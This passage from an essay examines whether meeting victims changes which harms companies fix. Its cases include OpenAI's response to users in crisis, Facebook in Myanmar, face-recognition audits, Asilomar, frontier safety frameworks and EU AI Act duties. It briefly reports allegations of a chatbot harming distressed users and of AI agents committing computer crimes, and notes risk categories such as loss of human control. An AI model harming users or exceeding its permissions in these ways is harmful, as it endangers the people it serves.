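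OpenAI was relying on a statistic, daily use, so neglect of statistics does not explain this. A person who returns to a chatbot every day because she is losing touch with reality raises that figure as much as someone who finds it helpful. Talking to users might not have revealed the problem either, since many of those in trouble thought the chatbot was wonderful. A study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to revealing it. The study surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could mean that heavy use harms people or that people who are struggling use ChatGPT more.

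The lawsuit gave OpenAI a financial reason to act, since a judge had already allowed most of a family's claims against another chatbot company, Character.AI, to proceed. But competition discouraged such action. In October 2025, the month OpenAI published its count, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

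### Strangers and foreigners

The August 2025 statement also addressed harm to people who might never use ChatGPT. OpenAI said that human reviewers look at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that they may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

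After a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, families of the dead and injured filed seven suits alleging that OpenAI could have prevented it (Michigan Public, 2026). The suits claim that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report her. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that further suits in September alleged that public relations officials had overruled the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this description of its decision.

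Before the shooting, reviewers could identify the user but not the people she might attack. If the allegation is true, the safety team still cared enough about those strangers to recommend a referral, but managers put the company's image first. That would be a failure of the managers' priorities, with no sign that closeness to users had distorted the engineers' judgement. If the allegation is false, the case may show only how hard it is to tell a real plan from a violent conversation.

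OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published two weeks after the first seven suits, describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In the company's tests of risks that emerge across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. The company did not mention the shooting, and such a system probably took longer than two weeks to build. OpenAI said it might try similar methods against biological and cyber risks. If it does, work prompted partly by known victims could help protect people against a catastrophe.

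Users abroad got some protections later. By August 2025 OpenAI had begun adapting its crisis resources to the United States and Europe, and it planned to reach other markets afterwards. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 2026) describes a claim by Charbel Habib, from Rabieh in Lebanon, over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), Mathias died in April 2026, and his father is the first plaintiff from the Middle East among 33 coordinated suits. It is unclear from the filings whether local resources would have saved Mathias. His father needed American lawyers to bring the case in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

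Litigation that started with one family has also begun to cover diffuse harms with no identified victim, although these are not its focus. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) gives the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. Most of the examples concern physical harm, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice, but the complaints also raise bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

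### Warnings from Myanmar

Researchers and activists warned Facebook's staff from as early as 2013, years before the worst violence in Myanmar, that people there were using the site to spread hatred of Muslims, particularly the Rohingya minority, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*. Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, had calls and online exchanges with the company between March and December 2014. He and other activists told Reuters they had also raised problems in a private Facebook group that included company employees. In 2015 David Madden, a tech entrepreneur who had worked in Myanmar, gave a talk on the subject at Facebook's headquarters in California, and about a dozen employees attended in person.

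The contact had some effect. The activists' examples included a page whose title threatened Muslims with genocide, and Reuters reports that the page came down. The system that let such pages spread changed much less. Users could post in Burmese, but Reuters found that the form for reporting a post was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. In early 2015, only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problematic posts, according to *Inside Facebook's Myanmar Operation* (Stecklow, 2018), a reprint of the opening of the Reuters investigation.

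In 2017, about 700,000 Rohingya fled a military crackdown. In April 2018, four years after Schissler's first calls, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers. That August, a day after the Reuters investigation appeared, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow", as NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar* reported.

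Contact therefore led the company to remove only an example that somebody could show to an employee, much as an interview with the blind recruiter would get one page repaired. To hire reviewers for a whole language, the company had to act on the rate of harm, which it did only after a catastrophe, criticism from a United Nations investigator and questions from senators.

The case is weaker evidence that contact made things worse, since nothing suggests that Facebook neglected the Rohingya because its staff were spending time with people nearer to them. Those who warned the company were mostly advocates and researchers, so the case is not evidence of how engineers would have reacted to meeting a refugee. Cost only partly excuses the neglect, since Stecklow notes that Facebook made $15.9 billion in 2017 and a few dozen reviewers would have cost a tiny fraction of that. But the company had little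 financial reason to spend even that on a poor country whose users had no obvious alternative.

Enforcement has improved since then but remains patchy. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 Facebook posts that its researchers judged serious enough for international law to permit or require restrictions. More than half disappeared within a month, before the researchers reported them. Reporting the rest achieved little, and more than a third of the 232 were still public after a further month. More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya. The researchers found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so these shares do not describe all hate speech in the country. They could not tell whether Facebook or its writer had deleted a post.

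### A budget for misinformation

Myanmar might have been an unlucky exception, but a leaked figure suggested a wider pattern. Sheera Frenkel and Davey Alba reported in the *New York Times* in October 2021 that Facebook devoted 87 percent of its global budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States, and 13 percent to the rest of the world. North America had about 10 percent of the site's daily users. Taking these figures at face value, the company spent this many times as much per user at home as abroad:

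(87 ÷ 10) ÷ (13 ÷ 90) ≈ 60

The true ratio would be slightly higher, since the 10 percent includes Canadians. Facebook replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. That is a serious objection to the ratio of 60, though the company did not give a full figure. Some of the gap could also arise because an English classifier takes much the same work to build whether it serves one country or ten.

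Facebook sent people to India, its largest market by number of users. In early 2019 its researchers spent two weeks interviewing 30 users in Jaipur and Hyderabad about misinformation and fact-checking, according to CNN's *Partisanship, employee dissent and 'dead bodies'*. Yael Eisenstat, who ran election integrity work for political advertising, had visited the year before. The Core's *What Meta (formerly Facebook) Knew About India* quotes her as saying that people showed her team troll farms and the spread of hatred, "imploring us to do something about it". She thought the company failed to enforce some of its policies partly to protect its relationship with the ruling party. Meta has said that it enforces its policy on dangerous organisations globally.

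If Eisenstat is right, managers gave too little weight to a harm that employees had seen firsthand. Her explanation fits the commercial motives that AI practitioners report for deciding whom to involve. However, she is a former employee who became a critic, and she could not know every reason for each decision.

The budget figure no longer describes how Meta treats the two groups. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States but continue it elsewhere for the time being (Meta's *How fact-checking works*). It now says it may show a post to fewer people if a fact-checker rates it false, but only outside the United States (Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*). Americans are as close to Meta's engineers as they were in 2021, so closeness cannot explain the change. Human Rights Myanmar links the company's new emphasis on "more speech,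 fewer mistakes" to American politics, and points to a sharp fall in how much content Facebook removes before anyone reports it. A policy made for American politics may have reduced protection in another country.

### A face the software could not find

Joy Buolamwini was both the researcher and the victim when, as a graduate student at MIT, she found that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, later tested whether commercial software worked equally well for different people.

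*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested how accurately three companies' software classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The software misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

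| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three of the original companies released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same paper and news reports, yet their software still performed about as badly as the original three companies' software had at first. This suggests that companies responded more to being publicly named than to learning about the problem. The comparison is imperfect because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos, and some companies may already have been working on their software.

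Buolamwini's closeness to the problem helped strangers, including women in countries the engineers may never have visited, because she turned her own experience into a measurement. A company could have answered a complaint about one face by fixing the problem for that face alone, but an error rate for a whole group gave engineers a target and let everyone else check whether they had met it.

The audit measured errors, so it could not help people whom the police or an employer would harm by recognising them correctly. More accurate software is worse for a protester trying to stay anonymous. Buolamwini and Gebru were aware of this kind of misuse, but an audit of accuracy encourages companies to make a system more accurate and does not address whether they should sell it.

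### Precautions without a victim

Scientists have also restricted their own work when there were no victims to meet. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide, in a published letter, to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread, though no such accident had harmed anyone. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk, but that some experiments should not go ahead yet. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year.

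The scientists acted within months, even though doing so set back their own careers somewhat. But they were partly exposed to the danger themselves, since laboratory workers would have been the first to fall ill. Lawyers at the meeting also warned them that they could be liable for an accident, and many of the scientists hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from doing it.

The public had almost no part in the decision, and the organisers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents examined it. The panel let the work proceed with extra precautions, so residents who might have been exposed were heard, but only after scientists had set the terms.

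Regulators later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the experiments were safer than Berg had feared. Asilomar shows that people can give weight to a possible catastrophe without meeting a victim, though they may have given this one too much. Their caution could still have been right on the evidence they had in 1975.

The response to ozone depletion is a better test of concern for strangers. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer, but no one could have traced a particular case to a spray can. The United States banned most aerosol uses of the gases in 1978, and governments agreed to limit them worldwide in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Public alarm helped, as did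 the discovery of severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985 and the prospect of profitable substitutes. The people who made these decisions were also protecting themselves, because they too depended on the ozone layer.

AI companies now have written rules for catastrophes that have not happened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. Each policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches one threshold in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

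In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but said it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had a victim to interview, and both learned about the risk from tests and from specialists in biology and security.

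The companies first wrote these frameworks before California required large developers to publish them, so the law does not explain why they did. They may have had other motives, since a framework can reassure governments, attract staff who worry about catastrophe and persuade legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary. Competition may also weaken a framework. OpenAI's 2025 version allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

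OpenAI's framework also shows that an organisation can pay attention to statistical and future people while neglecting present, named ones, which is the reverse of the usual worry about contact. The company had a process for catastrophic misuse by December 2023, but in the spring of 2025 it was not searching its users' conversations for signs of suicide. One reason may be that the framework selects for sudden or irreversible harms on a very large scale. If a chatbot contributed to a few deaths in each of many countries, no single event would come close to the framework's threshold, and another part of the company would have to notice the total.

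### Whether worry about catastrophe comes from a social circle

Nobody at these companies had met a victim of an AI-assisted pandemic, but many had colleagues and friends who feared one. Some critics think this explains the companies' priorities. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk relied on values most of humanity does not share, and that a small, unrepresentative group should not decide which risks matter. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold the AI safety community together and reinforce its ideas. On this view, catastrophic risk also gets attention through personal contact, because developers know people who worry about it.

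The charge matters most when somebody appeals to how many researchers agree. If *n* people have equally reliable opinions and their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only this many independent opinions:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If their views have a correlation of 0.5, 100 researchers count as about two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, they still count as only about nine. People who read the same essays and work for the same few funders are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same applies to a university department where everyone dismisses the risk.

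Researchers outside the AI safety community also see a risk of catastrophe from AI, which counts against a purely social explanation of that concern. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, most of whom do not work on AI safety. The median respondent to one question gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. However, about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

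In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk for eight weeks. The concerned group, recruited mostly on the recommendation of people in the effective altruism movement and one of its main funders, began with a median estimate of 25 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended at 20 percent. The sceptics, most of whom had strong records as forecasters, moved from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. How the groups were recruited supports the claim that concern is concentrated in a social network. But the discussions hardly changed either group's median, so the network may bring together people who already disagree with outsiders about how the world works, rather than create the disagreement.

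A developer could have learned to fear engineered pandemics from her flatmates and still be right about what a model can do. She can check by testing the model, preferably with biologists who have no stake in the answer. Insularity does more damage when it affects which dangers anyone tests for. Developers who constantly discuss pandemics with their friends may set careful thresholds for biological weapons and none for the slow loss of trust in institutions, without anybody having compared the two dangers.

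OpenAI's history gives some support to the idea that a preoccupation with extinction distracts developers from present harms, since the company prepared for catastrophe before it looked for distress among its users. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI gave figures on daily use more weight than the objections people raised to the April 2025 update. Commercial pressure explains that decision better than a preoccupation with extinction does.

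### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Meeting victims or their advocates is neither enough to make a company act nor necessary for people to take action. Facebook did not hire Burmese speakers in 2014 despite such meetings, while people went to Asilomar without them. A list of well-known cases cannot show how often contact distorts priorities.

| | The organisation acted early or quickly | The organisation acted late or did little |
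|---|---|---|
| It had contact with victims or their advocates | Face recognition at the three companies first audited | Facebook in Myanmar |
| It had no victim to meet | Asilomar; safeguards against biological weapons | Few known cases |

The bottom-right cell would contain the harms that teams overlooked because nobody told them, so it matters most to critics of relying on contact. It is nearly empty because a harm that nobody notices isn't recorded as a case. The ranking company's age gap would belong there if nobody ever compared the shortlisting rates.

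The rest of the table is biased too. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a product that harms distant people, and the teams at 500 of them have met stakeholders. If contact makes no difference, the same number of teams in each half will neglect the harm, say 50. Journalists will find it easier to write about a company that ignored a warning, because the person who gave the warning can describe the meeting. If they report half of the failures with contact but only a tenth of those without, readers will hear of 25 with contact and five without. Five in six of the published failures will involve contact, although contact had no effect.

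The selection of published cases can also favour those in which contact with a victim led to a repair. A company that repairs a fault after meeting a victim has a story it would like to publish, while one that finds the same fault in its records may mention it in a line of release notes. One widely told story with this appeal is that Volvo developed its three-point seat belt because an executive had lost a relative in a crash, but the story is hard to trace to a contemporary source.

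Details within a case, especially the order of events, can still rule out an explanation for a single decision. OpenAI's parental tools were under development before the Raines sued, so the suit cannot have been their only cause. Facebook removed a page that activists had shown it but left the reporting form in English, so its response to one example differed from its response to the overall rate of such content.

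A better sample would start with harms instead of scandals. A large company could list every harm it learned of in a given month through interviews, complaints, audits or its own data. For each one, it could record whether anyone on the team had met a victim, how many people were affected, how severe the harm was and how long the repair took. Researchers could then compare similar harms with and without contact, including those too minor or routine for journalists to cover. The company would also have to let somebody outside the team search its records for harms missing from the list.

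## Trials of ways to bring distant victims into view

A remedy for neglected harms has to make developers notice the harms, give them more weight, or both. Nearly all the experiments test how much weight participants give a harm, because the researchers tell them about it before measuring what they do. Institutions such as incident databases and regulators are supposed to help developers notice harms, but hardly anyone has run a controlled trial of them.

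### Showing people how large a problem is

*Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) tested whether people respond to the size of a distant problem once they have seen it. In London, 246 people, most of them students, spent nine minutes exploring the Amazon rainforest. Some wore a virtual-reality headset in a room heated to 32°C and scented with wet soil, while others watched the same material on a tablet. They then said how much they would give to protect 20 percent of the forest and how much to protect 50 percent. Half of them had to pay one of the two amounts, chosen at random.

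| Presentation and type of gift | Average gift to protect 20% | Average gift to protect 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Video, hypothetical | £10.34 | £17.53 |
| Virtual reality, hypothetical | £12.00 | £21.35 |
| Video, real | £2.27 | £3.56 |
| Virtual reality, real | £2.33 | £4.03 |

Chung summarises the response as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which gifts rise when the protected area grows by 1 percent. With only two areas to compare, each change is measured against the average of the two values:

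elasticity = (change in gift ÷ average gift) ÷ (change in area ÷ average area)

In the video group, after statistical adjustments, gifts rose by £4.15, or 49 percent of their £8.40 average. The area rose by 30 percentage points, or 86 percent of its average of 35 percent. The elasticity is the percentage rise in gifts divided by the percentage rise in area. Chung's figure was 0.576 for video and 0.588 for virtual reality. An elasticity of 1 would mean that gifts rose in proportion to the area, and 0 would mean that people ignored the area.

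The figure of 0.58 corresponds to the power *e* in the study of drowning birds, where *e* was about 0.02. If 0.58 held for much larger differences, people would treat a harm to 10,000 people as about 25 times as important as an equally severe harm to 40. That is far below the 250 times that would match the number of people harmed, but much closer to it than the three times that an *e* of 0.2 implies.

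The experiment can't show that either film caused the response, because no group read a plain text description instead. Each participant also valued both areas and so could compare them, whereas each shopper in the bird study saw only one number. Both films ended with a satellite map that zoomed to show how much forest each programme would protect. The map may have caused most of the response. If so, a software team could get much of the benefit from a chart that shows every harm in its backlog at the same scale.

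Chung concludes that video works as well as virtual reality, but the data are also consistent with the headset having reduced the extra amount people gave for the larger area by as much as £1.65 or increased it by as much as £3.38. Among people who wore the headset, those who felt more strongly that they were in the forest responded more to its size, but those who felt more moved did not clearly respond more. This hints that a meeting could deeply affect a developer without improving their judgment of scale, although Chung did not assign these feelings at random.

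### Asking about one victim first

Unit asking also aims to change how much weight people give a harm. It asks donors to consider one victim before the whole group. Hsee and colleagues' *Unit Asking* (2013) introduced the method and reported that it greatly increased donations, including in real fundraisers.

Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 1,039 Americans and imaginary money. Participants considered Christmas presents for 20 poor children, care for 20 koalas rescued from a fire, or firefighting at 20 places in a forest. Those who had first considered a single child, koala or place offered an average of $15.03, while the others offered $8.25. The increase was smaller than in two of the three original studies. Only some of the participants accounted for it, since about a third of those asked about children offered the same for all 20 as for one.

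A larger gift does not prove that people paid attention to the number of victims. This replication used only groups of 20, so its results don't show whether 200 children would have received more. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) varied the size of the group in four studies with 2,045 people. Unit asking raised donations, but they did not rise further as the group grew. In a fifth study, people were asked to value a benefit instead of donating, and their answers did respond to scale, with or without unit asking.

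A team that used the method might therefore do more for the 10,000 older applicants, but the increase would be the same if there were only 100. The team could also increase what it does for the forty recruiters by the same amount, which would leave the order of the backlog unchanged. Coleman and colleagues' version of unit asking likewise did not raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction.

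Unit asking may also fail when the single victim and the group belong to different projects. In one set of experiments, participants imagined deciding which projects an aid organisation should fund. Rating a project for one patient did not make them more supportive of a separate project for several, and in two of the three studies it made them less supportive. Support rose only when both questions concerned the same project. A backlog lists separate items, so it looks more like the case in which unit asking failed.

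Simply teaching people about the bias could be worse than doing nothing. In Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's experiment, the lesson reduced gifts to one girl without clearly raising gifts to the millions.

### Speaking for people in 2050

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have developed "future design", in which some participants speak as members of a later generation. In an early laboratory game, groups of three students played one after another. Each group could share 3,600 yen and leave the next group with 900 yen less to share, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group no worse off. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 percent of ordinary groups took the smaller sum, compared with 60 percent of groups in which the researchers told one student to speak for those who came later.

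The spokesperson also seems to have persuaded others. About 54 percent of the other students in groups with a spokesperson ended up favouring the more generous option, compared with 28 percent of students in ordinary groups. But the 60 groups belonged to only 12 sequences, and each group could see what the groups before it had done. One selfish choice early in a sequence could have influenced several later ones, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent decisions.

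Everyone in the game knew exactly how much their choice would harm the next group, so the spokesperson changed how much weight players gave to a harm they had already noticed. The same is true of a one-player version in Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*. Players first imagined belonging to the next generation and made a request of the present one, then returned to their own position and decided. Kuo and colleagues report that this made players 15.8 percent more likely to choose the sustainable option.

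Kuo and colleagues tried the idea on a real political question, whether to have a carbon tax, with 950 people in Taiwan. Half of them imagined travelling to 2050 and wrote down what they found there. The researchers then told them that they now represented future generations and that today's emissions would affect the climate. This half was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the other half to prefer the tax to no tax. Some may have taken the instructions as a hint about the right answer, and nobody had to pay the tax.

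The method does not always work. Kuo and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh that found a significant effect in rural areas but little effect in cities. They also cite a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

There is less evidence that speaking for the future helps people notice new harms. In *Compatible effects of adopting imaginary future generations and systems thinking*, Hara, Fuchigami and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 company employees and 15 students for five workshops. The participants discussed society in 2050 first as themselves and later as people living in that year, and they raised new issues and needs the second time. However, there was no comparison group that simply discussed the subject again, so some of the new ideas might have come from having another two and a half hours to think.

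The closest trial to one on AI developers tested civil engineers and other infrastructure professionals. In *Framing to reduce present bias in infrastructure design intentions*, Hancock, Klotz and colleagues (2022) asked 261 of them to plan a water system for a Canadian town. Half the briefs described the town as it "is", and half as it "will be" in 2035. The future tense raised the average design life from about 50 years to 58, and the longest acceptable payback period from 18 years to 21.

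The new wording made the professionals plan for longer, but it made no significant difference to their targets for sustainability, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, so it is not clear that they planned for less harm. People also dropped out of the two groups at different rates, with 147 finishing the present version and 114 the future one. If those least interested in the future gave up on the future version, that alone could have lengthened the average design life. A company could still test the wording cheaply by rewriting the specification for its next product.

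### Who speaks for absent people

Some parliaments have created offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament set up a commission in 2001 and let it lapse within about five years. Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's position in a general ombudsman's office from 2012. *Institutions for Future Generations* (2023), from JESC, a Jesuit centre in Brussels, draws on the Hungarian experience to propose a model for such offices.

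A spokesperson for future generations can identify threats nobody has raised and argue for giving them weight, even with people reluctant to discuss them. There is little evidence of how well this works. A country that creates such an office probably cares more about the future than its neighbours do, so better policies there would not prove that the office worked. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, thinks these institutions can influence public debate and strengthen accountability, but concludes that no single reform can overcome short-termism. *Future generations and intergenerational sustainability towards SDGs* (Ghinna and Kotani, 2025) reviewed 119 publications and found the available interventions and policies underdeveloped.

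Companies could appoint similar proxies for living people. The ranking company might pay an adviser from a charity for older workers to attend its monthly planning meeting. She would discover the age gap only if she asked for the shortlisting rates, but she could then keep the team from leaving the gap at the bottom of its list for a year. A trial could test the effect of advisers by assigning them to a random half of a company's teams and comparing which harms the teams with and without advisers repaired.

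Proxies can misrepresent the people they speak for. The adviser may know mostly professionals who lost senior jobs, while many of the applicants want part-time work in a warehouse. She may also come to depend on her fee. The company can check her claims by surveying older applicants, but nobody can survey people who will live in 2150. A proxy who expects them to be poor will ask for large sacrifices now, and one who expects them to be rich and to have cured most diseases will ask for small ones. Both would be guessing, influenced by the worries of their own time.

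A language model prompted to answer as an absent applicant has the same weakness. Its training text includes a good deal written by younger people about older ones. Collecting answers from a model and from students, as Tantalaki and colleagues did, cannot show what patients or job applicants would say. A team could use a model to suggest harms to look for in the team's records, but relying on it to judge how much applicants mind those harms would be riskier.

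### Watching a whole population

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that monitoring can protect statistical victims. In August 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. By July 1999 a national database of suspected side effects held 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine and compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October, and researchers later put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

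Babies also get this obstruction without a vaccine, so no parent could be sure what had caused it, and 15 reports could have been a coincidence. But the reports helped officials notice a possible harm, and without them nobody would have made the comparison so soon. Officials learned from the comparison how large the harm was.

The case also shows how monitoring can leave out foreign victims. Rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, nearly all of them in poorer countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. The American data measured side effects in American babies, who rarely died of rotavirus. After the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, children elsewhere had to wait years for a replacement.

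Databases of AI incidents exist, but there seems to be no study of whether developers who consult them repair more harms, or different ones, than developers who don't. Compulsory reporting would make the databases depend less on journalists. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that European law required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but may not require reports of future incidents. Even a complete set of reports would not reveal the age gap in the ranking software, because no single rejection looks like an incident.

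To find that gap, the company has to compare shortlisting rates. If it did not ask for ages, it would need a model to estimate them, perhaps from graduation dates. Suppose one in five people the model puts in the over-fifty group is younger than that, and the update did not affect younger applicants. The measured fall in the shortlisting rate would be 1.6 percentage points instead of 2, and the company would need about 9,500 applicants from each period to detect it, instead of about 6,000. The model would be most likely to misclassify people who graduated late in life.

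Monitoring does little to change how much weight developers give to harms, because someone still has to decide which rates to watch and care when one of them changes. OpenAI, for example, was tracking daily use before it looked for signs of distress.

### Duties under European law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter must assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, which addresses the failure to notice harms.

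Other parts of the code concern how much weight companies give to harms. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is being done. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, computing power and information. A manager who owns the risk of a cyberattack has a reason to work on it even if no victim has ever contacted her. The report bases its advice on the wording and purpose of the rules and on good practice in other safety-critical industries, not on measured results at AI companies.

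The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these systemic-risk duties on 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July. It delayed other parts of the Act but left these duties on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

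Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes a new proxy for absent groups: that month the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other, from a digital rights organisation, to represent non-commercial ones.

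After only four months of enforcement, no evidence on outcomes is available yet. Simply comparing incident counts before and after August 2026 would not provide it. If the duty to report raised disclosure from 10 to 50 percent of incidents, the count would rise fivefold without any increase in harm. Several large developers also had their own safety frameworks before the Act applied, so a company that tests for biological weapons today might have done so anyway. Better evidence would be internal company records showing that a legally required assessment had identified a risk nobody was working on, or had led the company to give a known risk higher priority.

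The duties cover only systemic risks within the EU, so a company need not assess a harm confined to Myanmar, although a safeguard built for Europeans will often protect people elsewhere. They apply to general-purpose models, not to products such as the ranking software, so they would not make anyone at the ranking company calculate the shortlisting rate for applicants over fifty. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and has separate rules for it, including rules on biased data, but the Omnibus postponed the main ones.
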